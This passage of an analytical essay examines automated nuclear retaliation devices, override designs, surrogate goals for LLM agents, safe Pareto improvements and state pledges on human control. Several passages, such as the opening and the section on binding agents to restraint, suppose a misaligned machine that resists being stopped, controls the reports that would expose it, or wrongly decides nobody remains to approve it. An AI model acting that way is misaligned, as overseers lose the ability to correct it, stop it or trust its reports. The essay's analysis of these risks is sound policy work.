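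The weakest assumption is that the override works as well against a misaligned machine as against a sound one. Engineers can test the override on a sound machine, but that reveals little about a machine that has a reason to avoid being stopped, so the owner might not discover the difference until it needs the override. The owner also has to notice that something is wrong, and the machine may control the reports that would show it. If the override works 90 percent of the time against false triggers but only 20 percent of the time against misaligned actions, the highest acceptable *m* falls from 2.4 percent to 0.3 percent.

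Ideally the override would work reliably in peacetime but not after a real attack. A nuclear attack might disable it by killing the people who hold the code or cutting the lines that carry it. But an attacker that understood this would spare both, just as it could avoid triggering Perimeter by leaving the leaders' telephones working.

### Binding the owner for a limited time

An owner could switch its device on only in a crisis, as Soviet leaders would have done with Perimeter. Schelling gives a similar example, in which a hitchhiker threatens a driver with a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. They may crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply, so the driver has to choose a speed whose risk is tolerable for that long. The driver can slow down once the gun is gone.

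If crises take up two weeks a year and false triggers are equally likely in every week, activating the device only in crises would remove 96 percent of the risk of a false trigger. If false triggers were ten times as likely in a crisis week, it would remove about 71 percent. The owner can retrain, repair or scrap the device during the other fifty weeks. But the device deters nobody in those weeks, and an adversary planning a surprise attack has a reason to strike before the owner switches it on.

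The owner also needs a way to switch the device off when the crisis ends, but could use the same switch after an attack. A timer that nobody can shorten avoids this problem. The owner might lock the device for three days, after which it returns to ordinary control unless somebody renews the lock. Killing the leaders would not help an attacker, because the device would retaliate long before the lock expired.

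If a deterrent expires after three days, an adversary can wait three days. Patell and Guest (2026) describe a similar problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where a state deposits valuable assets with a third party to guarantee its good behaviour. If the assets are returned on a fixed date, the state can wait until then and attack the next day. They add that even a limited period of safety gives governments time to negotiate. An expiring deterrent is likewise most useful when the danger will soon pass, for instance while reinforcements are on their way.

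A time limit reduces the harm from a misaligned fleet much more than the harm from a misaligned missile. For the runaway fleet in the earlier example, a two-week lock would limit the loss as much as cutting off supplies after two weeks, and the owner could tolerate an *m* of 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent. A missile does all its damage in one flight, so the lock would expire after the damage was done.

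### Making the override slow or hard to use

A delayed override can let the owner stop a mistaken attack without weakening the threat. Suppose the owner can always send a stop order, but the machine obeys it only after 24 hours. If the threatened retaliation takes an hour, the order comes too late to save the attacker, and the threat is as credible as if there were no override. If the machine starts sinking freighters, the order ends the episode a day later, with a loss of about 0.7. The adversary could demand that the owner send the order, and wait out the delay before attacking. But the machine would still retaliate against any attack before the delay ended, so the adversary would have to back the demand with some other threat, such as a trade embargo.

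This arrangement works when the deterrent acts quickly and the feared misbehaviour is slow. It doesn't help against a single mistaken launch, which is the main danger of a nuclear device.

Another possibility is to require several people to agree before the machine stops. Five officials who would each agree 90 percent of the time, independently, would stop it 59 percent of the time. After a real attack, though, all five would be considering the same facts and would probably all see that retaliation was pointless, so the adversary should expect them to agree. Patell and Guest make the related point that permissive action links, the locks that prevent people from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, restrict individuals but not the military as a whole. Similarly, requiring five officials to agree restricts each of them but leaves their government free to stop the machine.

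The keys would bind the government itself only if someone outside it held one of them. Schelling reported an unofficial story that when the US Treasury froze Chinese Communist assets during the Korean War, it knowingly also froze some belonging to non-Communists. These people could then no longer pay ransom for relatives in China, so threatening those relatives became less useful. An ally with a key could similarly protect a government from pressure. But the ally might want to stop a nuclear war even more than the government did, and it could be slow to agree when the machine malfunctioned.

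A law could instead punish any official who used the override after a real attack. Schelling observed that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect the potential victim, but also that the blackmailer can offer to pay the fine. Similarly, an adversary that had just won a nuclear exchange could offer the officials protection from prosecution, and the officials might reasonably doubt that any court would still exist to try them.

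### Automating less

A state can automate the transmission of a launch order but leave the decision to people, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. This guards against decapitation but not against a leader's loss of nerve. The state keeps full control until the decision is made, and no decision is left to an AI that might be misaligned.

A fixed rule is easier to inspect and switch off than a learned one, but it is also easier to evade, and it needs a condition that a machine can recognise. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. They consider the main technical challenge to be translating "aggression" into signals a machine can detect. That is harder than translating a condition such as "five nuclear explosions".

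A mixed design could let a fixed rule propose a launch and a trained agent veto it. If the agent's aims were wrong, the worst it could do through the veto is block a justified launch. In the worked example, it could do this 90 percent of the time without destroying deterrence, provided the adversary couldn't predict when. The agent might also catch errors that no rule anticipated, such as a false alarm from a rocket falling out of orbit. An adversary would have good reason to look for messages that reliably trigger a veto, so this design works better against accidents than against a clever enemy.

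### Leaving orders with officers

Britain solves part of the problem with handwritten letters. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Nobody else reads these letters of last resort, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

The adversary can't threaten the person who made the decision after such an attack. It can demand beforehand that the prime minister change the letters, but it can't check whether the prime minister has done so. The letters may still deter an attacker who has considerable doubt about their contents. If an attacker thinks that one prime minister in three orders retaliation and that commanders obey 80 percent of the time, it should expect about a 27 percent chance of retaliation, three times what deterrence requires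 in the example.

The prime minister can rewrite the letters at any time, and a commander can notice signs that Britain still exists. But the letters don't bind a prime minister who survives, so they don't help if a leader loses the will to retaliate.

The United States gave some officers advance authority to launch, a practice known as pre-delegation. Blair wrote in 1993 that American commanders had traditionally been able to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed they were still in effect. He called them an American version of the doomsday machine, "with less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". He also reported that the military held all the codes it needed for an all-out attack, contrary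 to the common belief that it had to get them from the president.

Spreading authority among several officers makes retaliation more likely, even if each is reluctant. If five commanders would each retaliate 10 percent of the time, independently, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. Spreading authority also makes mistakes more likely. If each commander has a 0.1 percent chance per year of launching wrongly, the combined chance is about 0.5 percent per year. That is the highest rate an owner expecting an attack every twenty years could accept from a machine. Blair wanted the president to revoke pre-delegation for this kind of reason.

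Officers with delegated authority can still be persuaded to change their minds, a possibility that a designer might remove from a machine. An adversary could try to persuade them too, but it would have to find and convince the right commander during a nuclear war.

### Forces that can wait

An owner has less need for any of these arrangements if its weapons can survive an attack. Schelling considered an attacker that must leave the defender with fewer than 100 missiles and whose own missiles each have a 50 percent chance of destroying their target. The attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800, so doubling the defender's force can triple or quadruple the number the attacker needs.

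Submarines offer a similar advantage because they are hard to find. A government that knows its submarines will survive can wait for hours or days after a warning, so it doesn't need a machine to respond within minutes. It also keeps full control of the response because it hasn't delegated the decision.

In the worked example, a device adds deterrence only if the attacker puts the chance of human retaliation below about 9 percent. Survivable weapons don't prove that anyone will use them, but an attacker about to destroy cities could hardly be that sure nobody would retaliate out of anger, duty or confusion. The case for a device is stronger when less is at stake, because more submarines wouldn't make a threat over a border province more credible.

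### Changing what the threat would destroy

Some researchers have tried to make failed threats less harmful without deciding who should be able to stop them. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving an agent an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, in the hope that enemies will threaten that goal instead of something valuable.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent runs his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she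 loses $100 as before, but Bob loses nothing.

One experiment tested surrogate goals on language models in 101 scenarios. The goal was for a model to give in to threats of burning money (the surrogate threats) exactly as often as it had given in to the corresponding ordinary threats. A simple instruction worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked best, closely followed by a three-step method. In that method, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

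The training had side effects. In 1,216 separate scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, the trained models changed their behaviour by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the three-step method. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that an equivalent response is much harder to define when the target can take countermeasures or a third party gets involved, as often happens in war.

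In deterrence, the threatened state would have to adopt the surrogate goal. Suppose a navy trained its command agent to try as hard to prevent the sinking of an empty hulk as the bombing of its main base. An opponent's automated deterrent could then threaten the hulk, and a false trigger would destroy only the hulk. Both governments would have less need for an override, because *H*, the loss from a misaligned action, would be small if the deterrent could attack nothing else.

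But the navy's government would have to let its agent give up something real to save a hulk. If it could overrule the agent, the opponent would go back to threatening the base. Carrying out either threat should also be equally bad for the opponent. Sinking a hulk is much less likely to start a war than bombing a base, so the opponent could make the surrogate threat more readily, and the navy would face more threats than before. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as a key obstacle, since the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

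Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates safe Pareto improvements with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets an expert commission decide whether to send the army to demand the desert or let the other country have it. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only a leader to make any demand, and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war.

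| | Both demand | One demands | Neither demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| With armies | −3 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |
| Without armies, actual value | 1 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |
| Without armies, value the commissions use | −3 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |

The commissions see the same numbers with and without armies, so they should make the same choices. In one equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and they clash one time in sixteen. With armies, that clash is a war, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. Without armies, the clash is harmless, and the average rises to 1. The countries can tell that they can't do worse without armies, even if they don't know how often their commissions would clash and haven't agreed on a fair division.

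*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method by letting the players make side payments. In the paper's version of chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. The players agree to play a symbolic version first, then act and pay each other according to its result. Each now loses only 2 in a crash, and every other outcome is at least as good for both as before. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements considerably more common.

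*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that renegotiate when their original choices would lead to a bad outcome for both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes a version in which the sides simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. It compares this to the old practice of settling a battle by single combat.

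All these methods need commitments that bind both sides. In the desert example, each country's instruction has to be public and conditional on the other's. Otherwise, one country could secretly send its army and take the desert from an unarmed rival. Similarly, a state that lost a simulated war would still have its real army and a strong reason to use it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, but later verification does little to protect a state whose enemy breaks its promise with a nuclear strike.

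Less destructive conflict may also encourage states to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to accept an improvement only if they can tell that it won't make their opponents more aggressive. It also warns that strictly banning an AI from changing its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal after a war had killed everyone who could approve. It suggests an exception for such cases. A military owner should be wary of that exception, because a misaligned AI could wrongly conclude that nobody was left to ask.

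### Binding agents to restraint

A state could automate its promise to spare an adversary that complies, instead of its threat to attack. Keeping a stop button is much less of a problem in this design, because switching off a machine programmed not to attack leaves the adversary just as safe, while switching off one programmed to attack breaks the commitment. However, the state could still replace the machine with one that is not programmed to keep the promise.

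Patell and Guest consider how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that frightened rivals don't attack before it has such systems. One proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Another is "automatic degradation", which would destroy or lock important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. A false trigger would harm the owner instead of the adversary, which makes the design safer for everyone else but hard to persuade the owner to adopt.

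Chan and colleagues suggest more ordinary tools for agents, including smart contracts, which are programs that make a payment when a condition is met, and deposits that an agent forfeits if it breaks an agreement. Agents could use these to promise to avoid a risky activity as long as others did too. But a smart contract works only if it has reliable information about the world. Two navies that disagree about whether a ship crossed a line would also disagree about whose radar the contract should use.

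Patell and Guest doubt that a deposit could outweigh the gains from dominating the world, and note that a state strong enough to do so might take the deposit back. They also consider training AI systems to refuse any request to help destroy another country. Rivals would have to believe both that the systems they knew about would refuse and that no secret ones existed. For the refusal to last, it would have to carry over to every system that these systems helped build, which would probably mean suppressing people's ability to change the systems' goals. Patell and Guest recognise that many researchers consider this ability essential for preventing accidents. A permanent promise of restraint therefore conflicts with human control just as a permanent threat does, though wrongly refusing to attack does less harm than wrongly refusing to stop.

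## What governments have chosen and the arguments over it

Several nuclear-armed governments have made the simpler promise that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. A launch requires a warning, a decision and an order that reaches the weapons. A government that promises only to leave the decision to people can still automate the warning and the transmission of the order.

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
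|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing, making and carrying out the president's decisions | Government policy |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | Political control of the weapons | Government policy |
| US, British and French joint paper, 2022 | Informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Joint declaration |
| US–China understanding, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint declaration |
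| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Weapon functions, checks on orders, human action in carrying them out | Statement of policy within a law |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | Recommendation |
| US Directive 3000.09, updated 2023 | Design and approval of autonomous weapons | Defense Department policy |

### What the promises leave open

The American review has the broadest wording. As Depp and Scharre quote it, people will take part in every step that is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover warning, and "executing" covers what happens after the president decides. A retaliatory machine that nobody could stop would break the part of the promise about ending nuclear use.

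What the human has to do is less clear. Depp and Scharre ask whether somebody could just hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or would have to examine the data and form a judgement first. Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. A later administration can also replace the 2022 policy without asking Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported in August that American nuclear policy was changing in other respects.

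Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, but that promise doesn't cover how officers will assess a warning. Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with wording close to the American review's.

The understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower and doesn't cover warning or transmission. When they met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Speakers on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, President Trump had not rescinded the understanding.

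A promise that a human will make the decision to launch also leaves room for an automatic system, because a president who switches one on in a crisis could claim to have made the decision then, with the machine only carrying it out. Schelling's commitments work this way, with the choice made early. Depp and Scharre think current American policy appears to prohibit such systems, but they want the United States to say explicitly that it will not build any system that has a standing order to launch and relies partly on algorithms.

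Russia has made no comparable pledge. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) names only France, China, Britain and the United States as having ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions. Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American commitment (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*). China has since matched part of it. Russia has upgraded its command post in the Urals. A retired general who helped develop the post says it can also work automatically.

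American law requires less than the policy does. In April 2023 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have denied funding to any system that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". The defence act for fiscal year 2025 instead includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. Congress set a firmer precedent in the 1980s, when it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences. Depp and Scharre suggest using that law as a model, because no future Pentagon could then drop the requirement without Congress.

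In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep these systems under human control, but most of those states did not vote for it.

No outsider can verify any of these commitments. Congress can question American officials, but a foreign government can't inspect another country's launch software. States also haven't agreed on a standard for such an inspection. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control". The Arms Control Association complains that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice.

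### Conventional weapons and nuclear-armed drones

The main American rule on conventional autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

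The directive also calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system. An American drone fleet guarding a strait could therefore choose its own targets and still comply, but a fleet whose owner had deliberately removed every means of recalling it would be hard to reconcile with the directive. The department can rewrite the directive, however, because it is the department's own policy.

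Nuclear weapons on drones fall between the two sets of rules. Firing a missile is a decision to strike, but a government could send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol without having decided to strike. Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out nuclear-armed drones because militaries sometimes lose contact with their drones. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact. The general in charge of America's bombers said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop" on nuclear missions, but this was not official policy.

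### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two Americans who had worked on nuclear weapons in government or the military, made the best-known argument against leaving everything to the president in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They started from the time available to respond. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles reduced that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They cited a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. They also feared that stealthy cruise missiles, which can approach from several directions at once, would destroy the command system before anyone could use it.

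They considered three alternatives to AI. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack and retaliate, though it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could strike first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles near its adversaries, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate.

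The automated system looks almost restrained compared with striking first, since it waits for an attack to begin. The president would approve a set of responses in advance, without time pressure. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and send the order. The strongest part of the case for this system is that the human control critics want to protect may already be mostly fictional. If a president really will have only six minutes, the alternative is that a frightened president chooses from the same list with less thought, or dies before choosing.

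Lowther and McGiffin were concerned with speed, not a president's loss of nerve, and did not say whether the president could cancel the response. They were also more tentative than their title suggests, warning that AI was "no panacea", that a learning system would have no nuclear wars to learn from, and that having only six minutes to respond would remain a fundamental problem even with AI's help.

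In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) denied that warning time had shrunk much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't reach inland targets such as an air base in Nebraska. Soviet submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien thought Russia had designed the new weapons to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin had said openly.

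O'Brien's second objection was that an AI might not receive reliable data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that plays the board game Go better than any person, but a Go program always has the correct position of every stone. Before a nuclear crisis, an adversary would feed American sensors false information, and once fighting began it might destroy the sensors and the links between them. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, backup communications, letters of instruction for submarine commanders like those Britain uses, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft.

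Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised another objection in an interview for *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019). He argued that a country with secure second-strike forces can tolerate a shorter warning because it will be able to retaliate anyway. Field notes Lowther and McGiffin's answer, that a second strike means there has already been a first. That is true, but their own system could also prevent a first strike only by deterring it, since launching in reply won't stop missiles already in flight. And because the system would not have to wait for an explosion, it would depend on the kind of warning data that were wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

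In October, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had attacked a straw man. He wrote that AI was one of four options and that its current limits might not last ten years. He added that people also make mistakes under stress, and that the United States had avoided nuclear disaster through layers of protection, which an AI system would also need.

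He was right that AI would improve quickly. But better AI would not repair a destroyed radar, and layers of protection use up the minutes he wanted to save. On 3 June 1980, NORAD took about three minutes to report that no sensor had detected an attack, which would be half the time available in a six-minute warning. The debate did not change the proposers' minds, and War on the Rocks published their *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in March 2024.

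### Why leaders might refuse a device that works

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands. The title of political scientist Dan Reiter's 2025 book, *Untied Hands: How States Avoid the Wrong Wars*, suggests the opposite. Horowitz draws on Reiter to argue that leaders want to avoid tying their hands over escalation so that they can control any use of nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, arguments that AI will make nuclear war more likely sometimes assume that governments will ignore this.

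A leader who commits irrevocably to a military response has to guess in advance which wars will be worth fighting. The guess may turn out to be wrong because the attack was an accident, the disputed territory no longer matters, or an ally has changed sides. An unstoppable device would prevent the leader from staying out of such a war, even if it worked as designed. This is one reason governments may reject a machine that would deter well in theory.

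Leaders also want to keep control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi reached their understanding easily because neither would have considered giving up the decision. A democratic leader who proposed doing so could expect to lose office, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to let anyone or anything else decide. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the understanding "low-hanging fruit" for similar reasons but gives Perimeter as a counterexample. Perimeter is a weak counterexample because officers still made the final decision.

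Leaders' wish for control can also lead them to favour automation. Horowitz points out that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse to launch. Software that carries out the ruler's order reduces the number of people who could refuse. But an autocrat with this worry would have little use for a system that he couldn't control either. He is more likely to automate the transmission of his orders and keep the decision to launch for himself, which makes disobedience rarer but doesn't make his threats any more believable.

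Fear of accidents makes both generals and politicians cautious about using AI in nuclear forces. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, says militaries want their weapons to work and test them strictly. Machine-learning systems are hard for them to validate, and nobody can test one against a real nuclear attack. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new technology more than it deserves. After some accidents they may trust it too little, and their confidence will match its performance only later. He offers this as a theory because there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear forces.

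### Who might build one anyway

Horowitz mainly predicts that a state's willingness to take risks with nuclear AI depends on its confidence in its second-strike forces. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first hour of an attack has much more to gain from a faster or more automatic system than one that is sure it could retaliate after any attack. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted. Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers also fits this prediction, because its weaker conventional forces make it rely more on nuclear weapons.

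This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which the acceptable rate of false triggers rises in proportion to the yearly chance of attack. The Soviet case supports half of the prediction, since fear of a decapitation strike led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter but not to adopt full automation.

AI could make more governments fear for their nuclear arsenals, because better sensors and faster analysis might let an enemy follow mobile missile launchers or detect submarines passing through narrow waters. Horowitz is sceptical, because a launcher can move in the time it takes to aim at it, and tracking submarines across an ocean would need advances in batteries and communications as well as software. The Institute for Law & AI thinks more countries might build dead hands if AI seemed about to neutralise nuclear arsenals.

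Schwartz and Horowitz add that a government losing a conventional war might want to automate a nuclear threat to stop the enemy's advance, even if it did not fear losing its missiles. They cite earlier attempts at nuclear blackmail by the United States in the Taiwan Strait and by Pakistan in the Kargil War. In their survey, automation made British politicians somewhat more willing to back down, which suggests that a desperate leader might see something to gain from it. The usual reasons for refusing to automate, the risk of a future accident and the wish to keep options open, also matter less to a leader who expects to lose power if the war is lost.

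### A ban, sanctions and stronger forces

Schwartz and Horowitz propose that nuclear-armed states sign a treaty banning automated launch. They concede that checking compliance might be impossible, but think states would face worse consequences for breaking a formal public commitment, especially if each signatory also wrote the ban into its own law.

The lack of verification is less damaging here than in most arms control. A secret device can't coerce anyone, so a state that wanted leverage from automation would have to announce that it was breaking the treaty. But a state could keep its system secret if it only wanted to be able to retaliate after a decapitation strike, as Moscow did with Perimeter. The treaty would therefore discourage automated blackmail more effectively than it would prevent hidden retaliatory systems. It would also need a strict definition of human control, because under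 a loose one a state could comply by instructing an officer to turn a key whenever a lamp lights up.

Horowitz's more basic concern is that the states with the least secure forces may refuse to sign, in which case the treaty would bind only those that had no intention of automating. He also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would share information about these systems in peacetime, making it easier to recognise a drone's mistake as a mistake. The Arms Control Association suggests talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Neither proposal would require inspections of launch software.

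Another proposal is to announce in advance that any state caught building an automated launch system will face economic sanctions. In the worked example, a perfect device saves 0.5 a year (10 × 0.05) for an owner that expects an attack every twenty years. If discovery were certain, sanctions costing more than that would outweigh the savings. If intelligence agencies would find only one such device in four, the sanctions would have to cost more than 2 a year. With the same odds of discovery, they would have to cost more than 8 a year for an owner that put the yearly chance of attack at 20 percent. The governments most likely to automate are thus the hardest to deter, and Russia and North Korea have already been under heavy sanctions for years.

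Sanctions on any government that claims to have such a system might also make the remaining threats more believable, if they mainly discourage bluffers. In the earlier example, 20 governments out of 100 had really automated and another 40 falsely said they had, so one announcement in three was true. If sanctions stopped 30 of the 40 bluffers and 5 of the other 20 from making the claim, 15 of the remaining 25 announcements would be true, or 60 percent.

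Schwartz and Horowitz consider stronger second-strike forces the surest protection for a nuclear-armed state. Submarines can provide much of the deterrence of a dead hand while leaving the decision to people. But Britain keeps missile submarines at sea, and the politicians in the British survey still became more willing to give way to an automated threat. Secure forces make a government less tempted to automate its own retaliation, but they do much less to help it resist another state's automated threat.

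New American missiles may also frighten the other side. McNamara saw in the 1960s that the Soviets took America's retaliatory forces for a first-strike threat. If new missiles raise Russia's estimate of the yearly chance of attack from 5 to 10 percent, Russia could accept twice the rate of false triggers from a dead hand. The missiles would then have removed America's reason for building such a device while strengthening Russia's. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China to go from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, and the Arms Control Association says all three powers are seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close perceived gaps in deterrence. Horowitz acknowledges a trade-off in a footnote, since larger arsenals might reduce the need for more dangerous uses of AI.

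How a state strengthens its forces therefore matters more than how many weapons it adds. Hiding missiles better, or protecting communications with submarines, makes retaliation surer without putting more of the other side's weapons at risk. New missiles accurate enough to destroy silos also make retaliation surer, but they do put more of those weapons at risk. By the same logic, Western governments are safer if Russia and even North Korea trust their own ability to retaliate, a conclusion those governments may dislike.

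The Arms Control Association would prefer that nuclear states give up plans for prompt retaliation and agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. This would add no warheads and would remove much of the time pressure used to justify automation. A government that fears a strike on its leaders would still want to settle who gives the order to retaliate if they are killed. It could leave instructions with officers, as Britain does.
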